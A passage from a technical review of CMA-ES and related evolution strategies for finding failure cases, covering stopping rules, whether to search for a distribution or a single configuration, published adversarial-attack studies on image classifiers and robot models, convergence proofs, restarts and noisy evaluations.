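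Increasing the population size has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate. In an approximation that Nomura and colleagues derive, the two matter only through the ratio of learning rate to population size, η/λ. A method that adapts the population size instead did better than LRA-CMA-ES on most of the noiseless functions and worse in most of the noisy tests. Nomura and colleagues still prefer to adapt the learning rate, because a fixed population size can match the number of available machines.

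These experiments allowed up to ten million evaluations without noise and 100 million with it, far more than the 1,000 grasps available to a tester. The covariance estimate averages over about 33 generations, or 200 grasps in the lamp search, so the tester would use a fifth of the budget before the estimate settled. Nomura and colleagues also limit their claims to landscapes whose local optima follow an overall slope, and warn that the method may even do harm on landscapes without one.

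### When to stop

A tester who needs only one example of failure can stop the search once the arm drops the cup, though it makes sense to repeat the grasp a few times in case the drop was a glitch in the simulator. The first drop doesn't show how bad the failures can get, so a tester looking for the worst case has to continue.

A search can also stop when σ, multiplied by the length of the cloud's longest axis, falls below a tolerance. Hansen's default tolerance is 10⁻¹² times the starting σ. For the lamp, that is less than the width of an atom, so 1 cm is more sensible if nobody can place the real lamp more precisely. A narrow cloud suggests that the search has reached a local optimum if the score is graded, but it may not be evidence of one if scores are tied. Step-size control cannot detect whether a better optimum exists elsewhere, so after reaching a local optimum, the remaining budget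 is better used on a restart.

A third rule, used by Liu and colleagues, stops the search when the best score no longer improves. One of Hansen's tests stops when the best score of each generation has stayed exactly the same for 10 + ⌈30n/λ⌉ generations, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the lamp, this is 20 generations, or 120 grasps. If the tester uses pass-or-fail scores and every draw has a 1% chance of making the arm drop the cup, the search has a 30% chance of stopping after 120 grasps without finding a drop. Hansen's test for slower stagnation needs at least 130 generations, or 780 grasps, which would use most of a 1,000-grasp budget. Both tests are better suited to objectives that take milliseconds to evaluate than to slow simulators.

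If the budget runs out without a drop, the tester can conclude only that this search, from this starting point, found none in that many grasps. With random search, if 300 independent settings all turn out safe, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of settings in the chosen range cause a drop. The same number of safe grasps from an evolution strategy doesn't support that conclusion, because most of them may come from a small part of the range. A tester with 1,000 grasps can use both methods by drawing the first 300 settings at random and starting the evolution strategy from the one with the most slip.

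## Searching for a distribution or for a single configuration

An evolution strategy searches by moving a distribution, which some robustness studies present as an advantage. Liu and colleagues' Eva-VLA framework uses CMA-ES to look for conditions in which robot-control models fail. They prefer to search for a distribution rather than a single worst configuration because, they claim, this explores the space more widely, reaches harmful regions faster and is less likely to get stuck on a local optimum.

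*AdvDreamer Unveils* also claims wider exploration and adds an argument based on noise from image generation. AdvDreamer takes a single photograph and uses generative models to show the object in a new pose. These models introduce random changes in appearance, and one such change could fool the vision model by accident. This is unlikely to happen across a whole range of poses, so if most samples from a distribution fool the vision model, the poses are probably responsible.

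In these claims, the distribution can be either a way to find a single configuration or the result itself. In the lamp search, the first use means the samples only guide the search, and the tester reports the single worst lamp setting. In the second, the tester reports a region, for example that the arm drops the cup in two thirds of grasps when the lamp stands roughly 30 cm to the left. Speed and local optima matter for the first use, while resistance to generator noise matters mostly for the second. Liu and colleagues define their goal as an optimal distribution, but they describe the algorithm as a way to identify the most damaging variations. AdvDreamer has results for both the distribution and its centre.

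### Why the best distribution is a single point

Both studies aim to maximise E[f(x)], the average objective under the search distribution p, as NES does. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so this expectation is at most the objective at the best configuration. A *point mass*, a distribution with all its probability on one configuration, reaches that limit if that configuration is the best one. Maximising the expected objective over all distributions therefore gives the same answer as finding the best single configuration. (If several configurations tie for best, any mix of them does equally well.) A Gaussian approaches this answer when its mean moves to the best configuration and its width shrinks towards zero. To end up with a wide distribution, the search needs something extra, such as a fixed width or a reward for spread.

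For example, suppose the objective is the share of repeated grasps in which the cup falls, and only the lamp's position matters. The arm always drops the cup when the lamp is in a 2 cm wide spot 30 cm to the right of the cup. It drops the cup in 70% of grasps when the lamp is on a 40 cm stretch of rail centred 30 cm to the left, and never drops it when the lamp is anywhere else. One unit in the search coordinates is 20 cm, so this landscape has a spike of height 1 and width 0.1, and a plateau of height 0.7 and width 2. The table gives the expected objective for Gaussians centred on each.

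| Width of the Gaussian | Centred on the spike | Centred on the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.02 (4 mm) | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| σ = 0.05 (1 cm) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| σ = 0.5 (10 cm) | 0.08 | 0.67 |

The best single position is on the spike, and the narrowest Gaussian also scores best there. The widest Gaussian puts only 8% of its draws on the spike, so it scores much better on the plateau. σ therefore determines which failure counts as worse, and a tester can choose it to match the real situation. If someone sets up the lamp by hand with a typical error of 10 cm, the tester should fix σ at 0.5 and search only for the mean. The expected objective is then the failure rate for a lamp placed with that error, and the plateau is the more serious problem.

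The same numbers matter when the distribution is only a means of finding a single configuration. A wide cloud averages out small bumps in the landscape, so the claim about local optima is partly right. But the cloud also averages out the spike. A search that starts with σ = 0.5 will usually move towards the plateau, and by the time σ has shrunk enough for the search to favour the spike, the cloud is at least 39 cm away from it.

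A reward for spread usually takes the form of an *entropy term*. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the search then maximises

E[f(x)] + λ · H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy and λ sets how much it counts. (λ is the usual symbol here too, but it has nothing to do with population size.) If p may take any shape, the solution has a density proportional to exp(f(x)/λ), so better configurations are more likely but others keep some probability. On the lamp's rail, which runs from −3 to 3, λ = 0.05 would put 95% of the draws on the spike. With λ = 0.1, the spike and the plateau would get about half each. With λ = 1, the plateau would get 49%, the spike 3%, and the remaining 48% would fall where the arm is safe.

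Choosing λ is therefore as much a judgement as choosing σ, and the right value depends on the scale of the objective. If the tester multiplied every score by ten, λ would have to be ten times as large to give the same distribution. A single Gaussian also can't represent the half-and-half solution. It has to either concentrate on one of the two regions or cover both, along with the safe rail between them.

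CMA-ES has neither a fixed width nor an entropy term. Its σ normally shrinks as the mean approaches an optimum, so the width of the final distribution depends largely on when the search stopped. This applies to both Eva-VLA and AdvDreamer, although both present the final distribution as optimal in their formulas.

### NATTACK and a cloud of fixed width

In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked image classifiers by searching for a Gaussian of fixed width from which most draws would fool the classifier, rather than for one altered image.

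A tanh mapping turns each draw into an image with valid pixel values. The attack then limits the difference from the original, typically to 0.031 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about eight brightness levels out of 255. It updates the mean along the NES search gradient. Li and colleagues tried several values for the width and kept it fixed at σ = 0.1. Their main experiments used up to 600 rounds of 300 samples, or 180,000 queries. For large photographs, they searched over a 32 by 32 colour grid and interpolated the result to full size. When the search ends, the attack draws images from the Gaussian until one fools the classifier.

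Their objective penalises an image only if the classifier ranks the correct label highest, so all misclassified images share the best score. A Gaussian whose samples are all misclassified scores as well as a point mass on one such image, so the objective itself doesn't favour a narrow Gaussian.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 13 defended classifiers. It succeeded on every image for six of them and on more than 90% of images for another five. Its lowest success rate was 47.9%, on a network retrained on adversarial examples. The NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which searches for a single adversarial image, reached 40.3% on that network and did much worse on several others.

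An ablation on one defence suggests that this difference has causes other than the distribution. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 42.3% of images there. Its success rate rose to 54.7% when Li and colleagues made the limit on pixel changes part of the objective, to 83.3% when they added the tanh mapping, and to 90.9% when they also rescaled the scores in each round. NATTACK itself reached 91.2%. The largest gain came from the mapping, which a search for a single image can use just as well. Both attacks also move a round cloud of samples of fixed width, so they differ more in how they formulate the objective than in how they search.

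Searching for a distribution also did not make the adversarial images more general. Li and colleagues tested images made for one defended network on the others and found that they transferred less well than images from a white-box attack.

*AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) keeps the same search but changes the shape of the distribution over images. It replaces the tanh mapping with a normalising flow, an invertible neural network that learns from ordinary images how to turn Gaussian noise into similar ones. The Gaussian is still round and has a fixed width, but a small move in it changes many pixels together, in ways that follow the structure of the image. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that the resulting changes are approximately Gaussian with dependent pixels, whereas NATTACK changes pixels independently. They aimed to make the images harder to detect. They also report higher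 success rates with fewer queries than NATTACK on defended models. This is evidence that the mapping is better, but only weak evidence on whether a distribution is a better goal than a single image.

### ViewFool and the entropy term

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to camera viewpoints instead of pixels, so a configuration has only six numbers (three rotation angles and three shifts). It uses the point-mass argument to justify an entropy term, and it gives four reasons for wanting a wide distribution. A wide distribution reveals more of a model's weaknesses, allows for imprecise placement of a real camera, guards against errors in the rendered images (reasoning that AdvDreamer later adopted), and helps the search avoid poor local optima.

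ViewFool first trains a neural radiance field on 100 pictures of an object to render it from new viewpoints. The renderer is differentiable, but a backward pass for one 400 by 400 pixel image would need more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient of the classification loss by sampling, as in NES, and calculate the gradient of the entropy term exactly. The search distribution is a Gaussian with a separate standard deviation for each parameter and no correlations between parameters, passed through a tanh. With 50 samples in each of 100 rounds, a search takes 5,000 renderings per object.

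They tested two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, on 100 3D models of everyday objects. Both were right about 80% of the time from ordinary viewpoints. The table gives the share of images the classifiers misclassified when the search could both rotate and shift the camera. The last column uses images of the original object instead of the reconstruction.

| Classifier | Search | Draws from the distribution | Centre, reconstruction | Centre, original object |
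|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random viewpoints | 54% | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | ViewFool, λ = 0 | 92% | 96% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | ViewFool, λ = 0.01 | 89% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 | Random viewpoints | 48% | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | ViewFool, λ = 0 | 85% | 91% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViewFool, λ = 0.01 | 82% | 92% | 88% |

The entropy term widened the distribution. For ResNet-50, it raised the standard deviation of the horizontal angle from 4.6° to 21.6°. Without the term, the distribution was narrow but hadn't collapsed to a point after 100 rounds. The wider region contained more harmless viewpoints, so the draws fooled the classifier slightly less often. With λ = 1, they fooled it in only 77% of cases, and the centre also became less effective.

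The benefit appeared at the centre of the distribution, mainly on the original objects, where the entropy term added 4 failures out of 100 for ResNet-50 and 11 for ViT-B/16. This is reasonable evidence that a wider search finds viewpoints that depend less on flaws in the rendering. However, when the search could only shift the camera, the gap between the reconstruction and the original grew slightly for both classifiers.

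There is also some evidence on local optima. Dong and colleagues ran three searches on each classifier, with shifts only, rotations only and both. In all six comparisons, the centre of the distribution did better with the entropy term, by a small margin of 1 to 7 objects out of 100. However, these comparisons are between a wide distribution and a narrower one, not between a distribution and a search for a single viewpoint.

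Dong and colleagues also tried the viewpoints on nine other classifiers and found that the entropy term's effect on transfer depended on the model used for the search. When the search used ResNet-50, adding the entropy term produced viewpoints that fooled all nine classifiers more often, by 3.7 percentage points on average. When it used ViT-B/16, six classifiers were fooled more often and three less often, and the average difference was only half a point.

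To imitate careless camera placement, the researchers moved the camera at random by up to 10% of each parameter's range around the centre. Viewpoints found with the entropy term remained harmful more often than those found without it. The researchers then filmed eight real objects from around the viewpoints that ViewFool had found with the entropy term. ResNet-50 misclassified at least 81% of the frames for each of seven objects and none for the eighth, an orange, plausibly because an orange looks much the same from every side.

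Dong and colleagues also used ViewFool's distributions to build a test set, ImageNet-V. They drew 100 viewpoints per object, producing 10,000 images on which none of 40 classifiers exceeded 50% accuracy. A search that returned a single viewpoint would have supplied only one image per object.

### GMVFool and several clouds at once

A classifier may misidentify a chair both from below and from behind, and a single Gaussian can't cover these two viewpoints without also covering the harmless ones between them. Dong and colleagues had suggested running ViewFool from several starting points or using a mixture of Gaussians. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the mixture in a method called GMVFool.

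The mixture has K Gaussians, each with its own mean, widths and weight. To draw a viewpoint, GMVFool picks a Gaussian with probability equal to its weight and samples from it. Each Gaussian is updated only from its own samples, and weight shifts towards the Gaussians whose samples do more damage. The entropy term acts on each Gaussian separately, and nothing in the update pushes two Gaussians apart if they settle on the same local maximum. GMVFool is therefore close to running K searches side by side with a shared query budget.

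The mixture did not make the attack stronger. The table gives the share of sampled viewpoints that each classifier got wrong.

| Search | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | DeiT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random viewpoints | 64.1% | 79.2% | 32.3% | 19.9% |
| ViewFool | 91.5% | 95.6% | 80.4% | 73.9% |
| GMVFool, one Gaussian | 92.1% | 95.8% | 80.6% | 74.0% |
| GMVFool, five Gaussians | 91.6% | 95.6% | 78.9% | 70.2% |

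The mixture did increase the spread. For ResNet-50, using five Gaussians instead of one raised the entropy from −10.17 to −0.69 but hardly changed the failure rate. Ruan and colleagues fairly take this as confirmation that the mixture captures more diverse viewpoints, but it doesn't show that the five Gaussians found five separate peaks. Splitting one Gaussian into five equally wide ones, however far apart, can raise the entropy by at most ln 5, or about 1.6. Most of the rise of 9.5 must therefore have come from wider Gaussians. Each received only about a fifth of the samples, which may be why they narrowed less.

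Ruan and colleagues designed GMVFool to supply images for *adversarial training*, which means training a network on inputs that make it fail. They alternated between updating the viewpoint distributions, now with 15 Gaussians per object, and training the network on ordinary photographs and images of the objects from sampled viewpoints. They used 900 three-dimensional objects for training and 100 for testing. The table gives accuracy on the test objects under each attack.

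| Viewpoints added in training | ResNet-50, ViewFool | ResNet-50, GMVFool | ViT-B/16, ViewFool | ViT-B/16, GMVFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 9.0% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Random | 34.8% | 33.5% | 62.0% | 67.3% |
| From ViewFool | 55.1% | 58.8% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| From GMVFool | 59.8% | 59.6% | 82.8% | 83.1% |

Training on harmful viewpoints found by search added 15 to 25 percentage points over training on random ones. Using the mixture added another 1 to 5. This further gain was largest against ViewFool, an attack not used in training, so it doesn't come only from familiarity with the kind of viewpoint the mixture produces.

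A distribution is convenient for training because each new image requires only a draw and a rendering. After the first round, Ruan and colleagues updated the distribution of just one object per class in each pass through the data, and the other distributions remained useful. Late in training, however, the distributions narrowed despite the entropy term, and the network began to overfit. To counter this, they used the distribution of another object in the same class half the time. Using too many Gaussians or swapping distributions too often made the results worse.

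The improvement was much smaller on real photographs. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%, compared with 36.0% after training on random viewpoints.

An extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), claims that GMVFool is 160 times as fast as ViewFool. Both methods search for a distribution, so this isn't evidence that distributions speed up a search. The speedup more likely comes from GMVFool's use of a much faster version of the neural radiance field. The extended version also uses a distribution to certify robustness. It builds a smoothed classifier, which bases its answer on many slightly different viewpoints, and calculates how far the viewpoint can move before that answer might change. This guarantee covers only the smoothed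 classifier, not the original one.

### What AdvDreamer measured

AdvDreamer returned to a single Gaussian but used CMA-ES, so the distribution can capture correlations between parameters. It varies three rotation angles, two shifts and the object's size. For each candidate, it builds a rough three-dimensional model from the photograph, applies these changes, and blends the result back into the background. In each generation, it takes the ten images that most lower the vision model's score for the correct label, selects the five that look most natural, and weights those five equally. The formula as printed would select the least natural images, but the selected images did become more natural, so this is probably a sign error. The search stops after 15 generations, by which point the attack's success rate has levelled off.

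OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, one of the models tested, matches images with written labels. Its accuracy was 98.0% on the original photographs, 62.6% on random poses, 54.0% on poses sampled from the learnt distribution, and 18.0% on the pose at the distribution's centre.

The search thus found harmful single poses, but samples from its distribution were not much more harmful than random poses. Random poses account for 35 points of the 44-point drop on the samples, and the search added fewer than nine. Some of those 35 points may not be due to pose, because the original photographs did not pass through the generative models. The other five models gave similar results. Averaged over all six, accuracy was 59% for random poses, 52% for samples and 17% for the distribution's centre.

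The spike at σ = 0.5 shows this pattern. More than half of the samples were harmless, so the distribution does not describe a region in which the model mostly fails. The number of parameters probably sharpens the contrast between the centre and the samples. In a six-dimensional Gaussian, only about 1.4% of draws land within one standard deviation of the centre, and the typical distance is about 2.4 standard deviations. The centre can therefore be far more harmful than almost anything the distribution produces. A point mass at the centre would also have a higher failure rate than the distribution that AdvDreamer calls optimal.

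*AdvDreamer Unveils* finds that searching for a distribution has an advantage over searching for a single configuration when the poses are transferred to other models. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for poses found with OpenCLIP.

| Model tested | Samples from the distribution | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP itself | 44 | 80 |
| ALBEF | 28 | 37 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 37 | 56 |
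| Meta-CLIP | 42 | 61 |
| BLIP | 34 | 52 |
| BLIP-2 | 34 | 52 |
| SigLIP | 40 | 61 |

The drop caused by the samples shrank from 44 points on OpenCLIP to an average of 36 on the other models, while the drop caused by the centre shrank from 80 to 53. *AdvDreamer Unveils* argues that the distribution's smaller transfer gap suggests it captures weaknesses the models share. But the centre caused a larger drop on every model, so a tester who could try only one pose on an unknown model should choose the centre.

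A small transfer gap is also easy to get. Even random poses should have one, because they aren't aimed at any model. The learnt distributions seem to behave partly like random poses. BLIP scored 51.3% on samples from the distribution learnt on BLIP, but 48.4% on samples from the one learnt on OpenCLIP. If the first distribution had captured BLIP's particular weaknesses, samples from it should have given BLIP the lower score.

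The experimenters also tested whether the distribution marks out the most vulnerable region. For five photographs, they multiplied the covariance matrix by different factors and drew 100 samples at each setting. The success rate fell steadily as the distribution grew wider than the learnt one. *AdvDreamer Unveils* concludes that the search had found the most vulnerable region, but the test can't establish this, because widening a distribution around any local optimum brings in less harmful configurations. In the lamp example, widening the distribution lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.08 around the spike and from 0.70 to 0.67 around the plateau, so the score falls at both the best place and the second best. Sampling around other, distant poses would be a better test.

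The claim about generator noise has only indirect support. The experimenters reproduced the poses found for 12 real objects and filmed them, producing 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP got every generated image wrong but 51.3% of the filmed frames right. It was right on all the ordinary photographs of these objects, so the poses themselves evidently matter. Still, much of the effect did not carry over to the filmed frames, which *AdvDreamer Unveils* attributes to differences between generated and real images and to changes in the camera's position. The experiment did not include a search for a single pose, so it is unknown whether the result of such a search would have carried over less well.

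### The missing comparison

For CMA-ES, the choice between a distribution and a single configuration is partly a matter of reporting. A tester who wants the worst lamp setting and one who wants the whole distribution run the same program with the same queries, then report different parts of the result. To show that using a distribution makes the search faster or less likely to get stuck, an experiment would have to compare CMA-ES with a method that moves a single point, such as one that estimates the gradient from small changes to each parameter. Both methods would need the same starting settings and query budget, and enough repeated runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. Neither Liu and colleagues nor *AdvDreamer Unveils* supports these claims with such a comparison. Their main baseline is random configurations, and beating it shows that searching helps, but not that searching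 with a distribution is better than moving a single point.

It is a mathematical fact that the expected objective alone favours a point mass, and that averaging over a wide Gaussian flattens narrow peaks, including ones the tester would want to find. ViewFool's measurements support a modest benefit from an entropy term when images of the real object differ from the rendered ones, and GMVFool's support a modest benefit from using mixtures in training. Neither result necessarily applies to CMA-ES, which has no entropy term and uses only one Gaussian. These studies do not show that CMA-ES's distribution reaches harmful regions faster, or avoids local optima more reliably, than a search for a single configuration.

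## Convergence guarantees and local optima

Existing proofs show that an evolution strategy converges quickly to a single optimum, but they don't show that CMA-ES avoids local optima. Most assume that the function has only one optimum. Gissler (2026), in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima*, allows several and proves that a search that starts close enough to one of them, with a small enough step size, will very probably converge to it.

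### Climbing one hill

These proofs concern *linear convergence*, meaning the distance from the mean to the optimum shrinks by a roughly constant factor per generation. If that factor is 0.9, the lamp search takes about 28 generations, or 170 grasps, to get from 20 cm to 1 cm from the worst position, and another 28 generations to get to about half a millimetre. *A Superlinearly Convergent Evolution Strategy* (Glasmachers, 2025) cites a general result that no method based only on rankings can converge faster than linearly. Pure random search is much slower. To halve the typical distance between its best draw and the optimum, it needs four times as many draws with two parameters and about a thousand times as many with ten.

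Toure, Auger and Hansen (2021), in *Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions*, analysed strategies that average several candidates and adapt σ but keep the cloud round. Their result applies to *scaling-invariant* landscapes, where moving two settings towards or away from the optimum by the same factor never changes which of them scores higher. In symbols, with the optimum at x* and any a > 0,

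f(x* + u) ≤ f(x* + v) exactly when f(x* + a·u) ≤ f(x* + a·v)

On a round hill, scaling two points' distances from the top by the same factor doesn't change which point scores higher. The same is true of a long straight ridge with a single top and of some landscapes with sudden jumps, but not of a landscape with two hills. Suppose a lamp slides along a rail, and its score has a high peak at position 0, a valley at 1 and a lower peak at 2. Position 2 scores higher than position 1. Halving both distances from the high peak gives positions 1 and 0.5, and the order reverses because 1 is in the valley while 0.5 is on the slope of the high peak.

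The proof follows the distance from the mean to the optimum, measured in step sizes:

z = (m − x*)/σ

The normalized offset z is the mean's offset from the peak divided by the step size. A mean 20 cm from the peak with a step size of 10 cm has the same z as a mean 2 cm away in the same direction with a step size of 1 cm. On a scaling-invariant landscape, the same random draws give the same ranking in both cases. The next z therefore depends only on the current z and fresh random numbers, so the sequence of z values is a *Markov chain*.

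Toure and colleagues then show that this chain is stable, so z settles into a steady pattern of random variation. Their main condition is that σ grows on average on a uniform slope. When z is large, the cloud is tiny compared with its distance from the peak, so the slope across it is nearly uniform. σ then grows, which brings z back down. For the simplified step-size rule in these proofs, the lamp's default weights easily meet the condition. On a slope, they give an average squared uphill move of at least 1.01σ², while the condition requires more than 0.49σ², the value a random ranking would give.

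Once z is stable, the average change in log σ per generation approaches a constant r. The distance to the optimum is σ times the length of z, so the logarithm of the distance changes at the same average rate, and the search converges linearly if r is negative. Toure and colleagues proved that r exists but could determine its sign only by numerical simulation. Gissler has since proved that r is negative on quadratic hills, provided that the learning rate for the mean is small and strong damping slows the changes in σ.

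### Extending the proof to CMA-ES

Full CMA-ES is harder to analyse because the Markov chain must also include the shape of the sampling distribution and the two evolution paths. In *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES*, Gissler, Wolf and colleagues (2024) proved two properties needed for a stability proof. The chain is irreducible, which roughly means that its starting state does not confine it to a separate part of the state space, and it does not move through the states in a fixed cycle. They called this a first major step, but whether the chain is stable remained an open question.

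The convergence analysis does not cover some of what testers do. It excludes negative weights, which the default version of CMA-ES uses, and assumes that every set of equally good settings has zero volume, so that ties almost never occur. A pass-or-fail objective violates this second assumption because all the safe lamp settings share one score.

Armand Gissler completed a convergence proof for CMA-ES in his 2024 doctoral thesis at the École Polytechnique. He later described the proof as covering ellipsoidal functions, whose contours are nested ellipsoids of the same shape. Glasmachers cites the thesis for a rate of convergence that does not depend on the particular problem. Once the covariance matrix has adapted, CMA-ES should therefore climb a long hill as fast as a round one. This strongly supports covariance adaptation, but only on landscapes with a single, very regular hill.

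Another approach analyses the average motion of the search distribution. *Operator Calculus for Population-Based Optimization* (2026) gives conditions under which this average converges for methods like CMA-ES. The actual algorithm takes random steps of finite size, so it needs a further condition. In a numerical example with such steps, only a minority of runs stayed in the region that the proof covers, although their median rate of progress matched the prediction.

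The simplifications in this kind of theory may matter in practice. In 2023, Gissler benchmarked several versions of CMA-ES that he had modified to make proofs easier. They performed much like the original overall, but fell furthest behind it on landscapes with long narrow ridges, where a tester has the most reason to adapt the covariance matrix. This was probably because their covariance updates did not use an evolution path.

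### Which hill the search climbs

In the title of Toure and colleagues' paper, "global" means that the result holds from any starting point and any initial step size. They explicitly exclude functions with more than one optimum, so "global" does not mean that the search finds the best of several.

"Global convergence" can also mean reaching the best peak eventually. *Theory of Evolution Strategies* explains that convergence with probability one is easy to prove for a wide class of functions, but that the guaranteed convergence is slow. One sufficient condition is that every sample has at least some fixed chance, however small, of landing near the best peak. Ordinary CMA-ES does not meet this condition, because its sampling distribution shrinks. When σ is 0.1 in every direction, a peak 3 units from the mean is 30 standard deviations away.

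Gissler's 2026 theorem covers landscapes with several peaks, for a strategy with a round cloud and no evolution paths. Near a smooth peak, the landscape is almost a quadratic hill. The proof compares two searches that use the same random draws, one on the real landscape and one on the quadratic hill. If σ is small enough, the two searches very probably rank their candidates identically in every generation from some point on, so the real search converges as it would on the quadratic hill. This is not certain, because a Gaussian can always produce a distant draw. The theorem assumes almost nothing about the rest of the landscape, which may contain any number of higher peaks.

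For a tester, this theorem describes how a search can get stuck at a local optimum. Gissler illustrates it with runs on the ten-parameter Rastrigin function that start 0.05 units from either the global optimum or a local one, with σ = 0.01. Each run converges linearly to the nearby optimum, so fast, steady convergence is no evidence that a search has found the worst failure. The runs used a learning rate of 0.2 and a damping constant of 50, which are far more conservative than the defaults, so they do not show how often standard CMA-ES would get stuck.

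### How searches fail and what the remedies cost

The *basin* of a hill is the area from which a steady climb leads to its top. A search can fail by settling in the wrong basin, but it can also fail in other ways, and the remedies require different amounts of resources.

| Problem | Symptom | Remedy | Cost in queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search settles in one basin | Runs from different starts end at different settings, with different scores | Several starts, or a larger population | k runs cost k times as much; doubling λ doubles the cost of a generation |
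| σ shrinks too early | Settings just outside the final cloud score higher | Continue from the end point with a wide cloud | Up to one more run |
| The objective is flat | Most candidates tie and the mean wanders | A graded score, or random draws until one scores differently | None for a graded score; 1/p draws on average if a fraction p of settings scores differently |
| Noise misranks candidates | Repeating a generation changes the order | Average several runs of each candidate | k repeats cost k times as much |
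| A bound traps the search | The mean stays at the bound and many candidates share one value | Resampling or a penalty instead of clipping; a start away from the bound | None for a new rule; up to one more run for a new start |

The tester can check whether σ shrank too early by moving one parameter at a time a short distance in each direction from the end point, but far enough to land well outside the cloud of samples. For the lamp, this takes four grasps. If one scores clearly higher, the search stopped on a slope. If none does, the end point may still lie on a diagonal ridge that all four moves missed, so a few random directions are worth testing too.

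A search that ends at a bound is also ambiguous, because it may have got stuck there or the worst lamp position may really be at the end of the rail. If a second run started from the other side of the range ends at the same place, the first run is less likely to have been stuck. If the second run finds a worse setting inside the range, the first was stuck.

### Restarts

Suppose one run has a probability of 0.3 of reaching the basin with the worst failure. The probability that at least one of five independent runs reaches it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. With nine runs it rises to 0.96. If a single run's probability is only 0.05, five runs give 0.23, and reaching 0.95 takes 59 runs. A tester who can try 1,000 grasps and needs 200 per run can do five runs.

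The same number of evaluations could instead support a larger population. Toure and colleagues explain that the best step size on a round hill increases with the number of selected candidates, so a larger population searches less locally. One run with λ = 30 uses as many evaluations per generation as five runs with λ = 6. If all the runs last equally many generations, the single large run is better only if its probability of reaching the right basin exceeds 0.83.

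The tester does not know these probabilities in advance, and even if five runs from random starts all end on the same hill, they may have missed a worse failure. If the worse failure's basin attracts 30% of runs, all five would miss it 17% of the time. If it attracts 10%, they would miss it 59% of the time. The starts should be spread over the whole range, because five runs from the middle of the rail may all have almost no chance of reaching a hill at one end.

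Two standard schemes automate restarts. *IPOP*, short for increasing population, doubles the population at every restart. If each lamp run lasts 40 generations, populations of 6, 12 and 24 use 240, 480 and 960 grasps, so a limit of 1,000 grasps is enough for only the first two runs. Five such runs would use 31 times as many grasps as the first one, compared with five times as many if the population stayed constant. *BIPOP* alternates between runs with growing populations and shorter runs with small ones, and gives each kind about half of the evaluations.

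Which restart scheme works better depends on how the local optima are arranged. Glasmachers compared two evolution strategies that restart with growing populations with NEWUOA, which fits quadratic models and has no population to enlarge when it restarts. The evolution strategies did better on test functions whose many local optima follow an overall slope, such as the Rastrigin function. NEWUOA did better on functions without such a slope, which Glasmachers attributes to its very large number of short runs. This is only indirect evidence about restarts, because the methods also differ in many other ways.

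The lamp's two local optima have separate causes, one glare and the other a shadow, so there is no reason to expect an overall slope in the objective from one to the other. Several short runs from different starting points are the safer choice in this case.

### EvolBA and label-only attacks

*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) uses CMA-ES to attack image classifiers that return only a label. Tajima and Ono argue that earlier attacks of this kind search only a small region, get stuck in local optima and depend too much on the image they start from. These attacks can also move in the wrong direction on flat parts of the landscape. Like the face-recognition attack by Dong and colleagues, EvolBA starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original.

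EvolBA first uses a binary search to bring the starting image to the boundary where the label changes. It then draws candidates from a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix over every pixel value. The objective is the distance from the original image, with a penalty for any candidate that the classifier labels correctly.

To choose a direction for the mean, EvolBA adds up the steps that kept the wrong label and subtracts some of the steps that restored the correct one. The usual update would instead pull the mean towards the original image and back into the region of correct labels. EvolBA first tries a step equal to the current distance from the original divided by √t, where t counts generations, so after 100 generations it tries a tenth of the distance. If the new image gets the correct label, the attack halves the step until the wrong label returns.

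Another binary search then moves the image back towards the original. If the image ends up further from the original than before, EvolBA halves the step again and repeats the search. After a limited number of failures, it leaves the mean unchanged.

Most of this procedure is local because it follows one boundary from one image and avoids accepting moves that increase the distance. Tajima and Ono call CMA-ES more local than other evolutionary algorithms and warn that it can converge too early, so they added a jump that replaces the fine detail in the current image with fine detail from a fractal pattern. The same operation can supply the starting image. It exploits the sensitivity of many classifiers to fine detail and needs no knowledge of the model under attack.

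Tajima and Ono report that EvolBA found smaller perturbations than earlier methods on images where those methods have difficulty, and they describe it as competitive in general. This fits their diagnosis that the earlier methods get stuck in local optima, since a stuck search would leave a large perturbation. But the evidence is weak, because a better starting image or a better rule for choosing directions could produce the same gain without escaping a local optimum. A more direct test would be to run an earlier attack many times on each difficult image, from different starting images. If the final distances varied widely, the attack was probably getting stuck, and simple restarts might do as well as EvolBA. The results are also poor evidence that CMA-ES avoids local optima, since EvolBA's designers added the jump because they expected CMA-ES to get stuck.

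### Noisy runs and inflated scores

Suppose two lamp settings have true average slips of 6 mm and 7 mm, and single grasps vary with a standard deviation of 2 mm. One grasp at each setting puts them in the wrong order 36% of the time. Averaging four grasps reduces this to 24%, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 8%. At sixteen grasps per candidate, a budget of 1,000 grasps would cover only 62 candidates, enough for ten generations of six.

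The problem gets worse as the search converges, because the true differences between candidates shrink with the cloud while the noise stays the same. It is therefore more efficient to use single grasps early on and save the repeats for later generations. *TRINITY* (2025), which describes a coordinator for language models, analyzes CMA-ES under noise and finds that the number of repeats per candidate needed for reliable rankings grows with the logarithm of the population size λ. Going from 6 candidates to 24 would require about 1.8 times as many repeats per candidate, and so about seven times as many grasps per generation.

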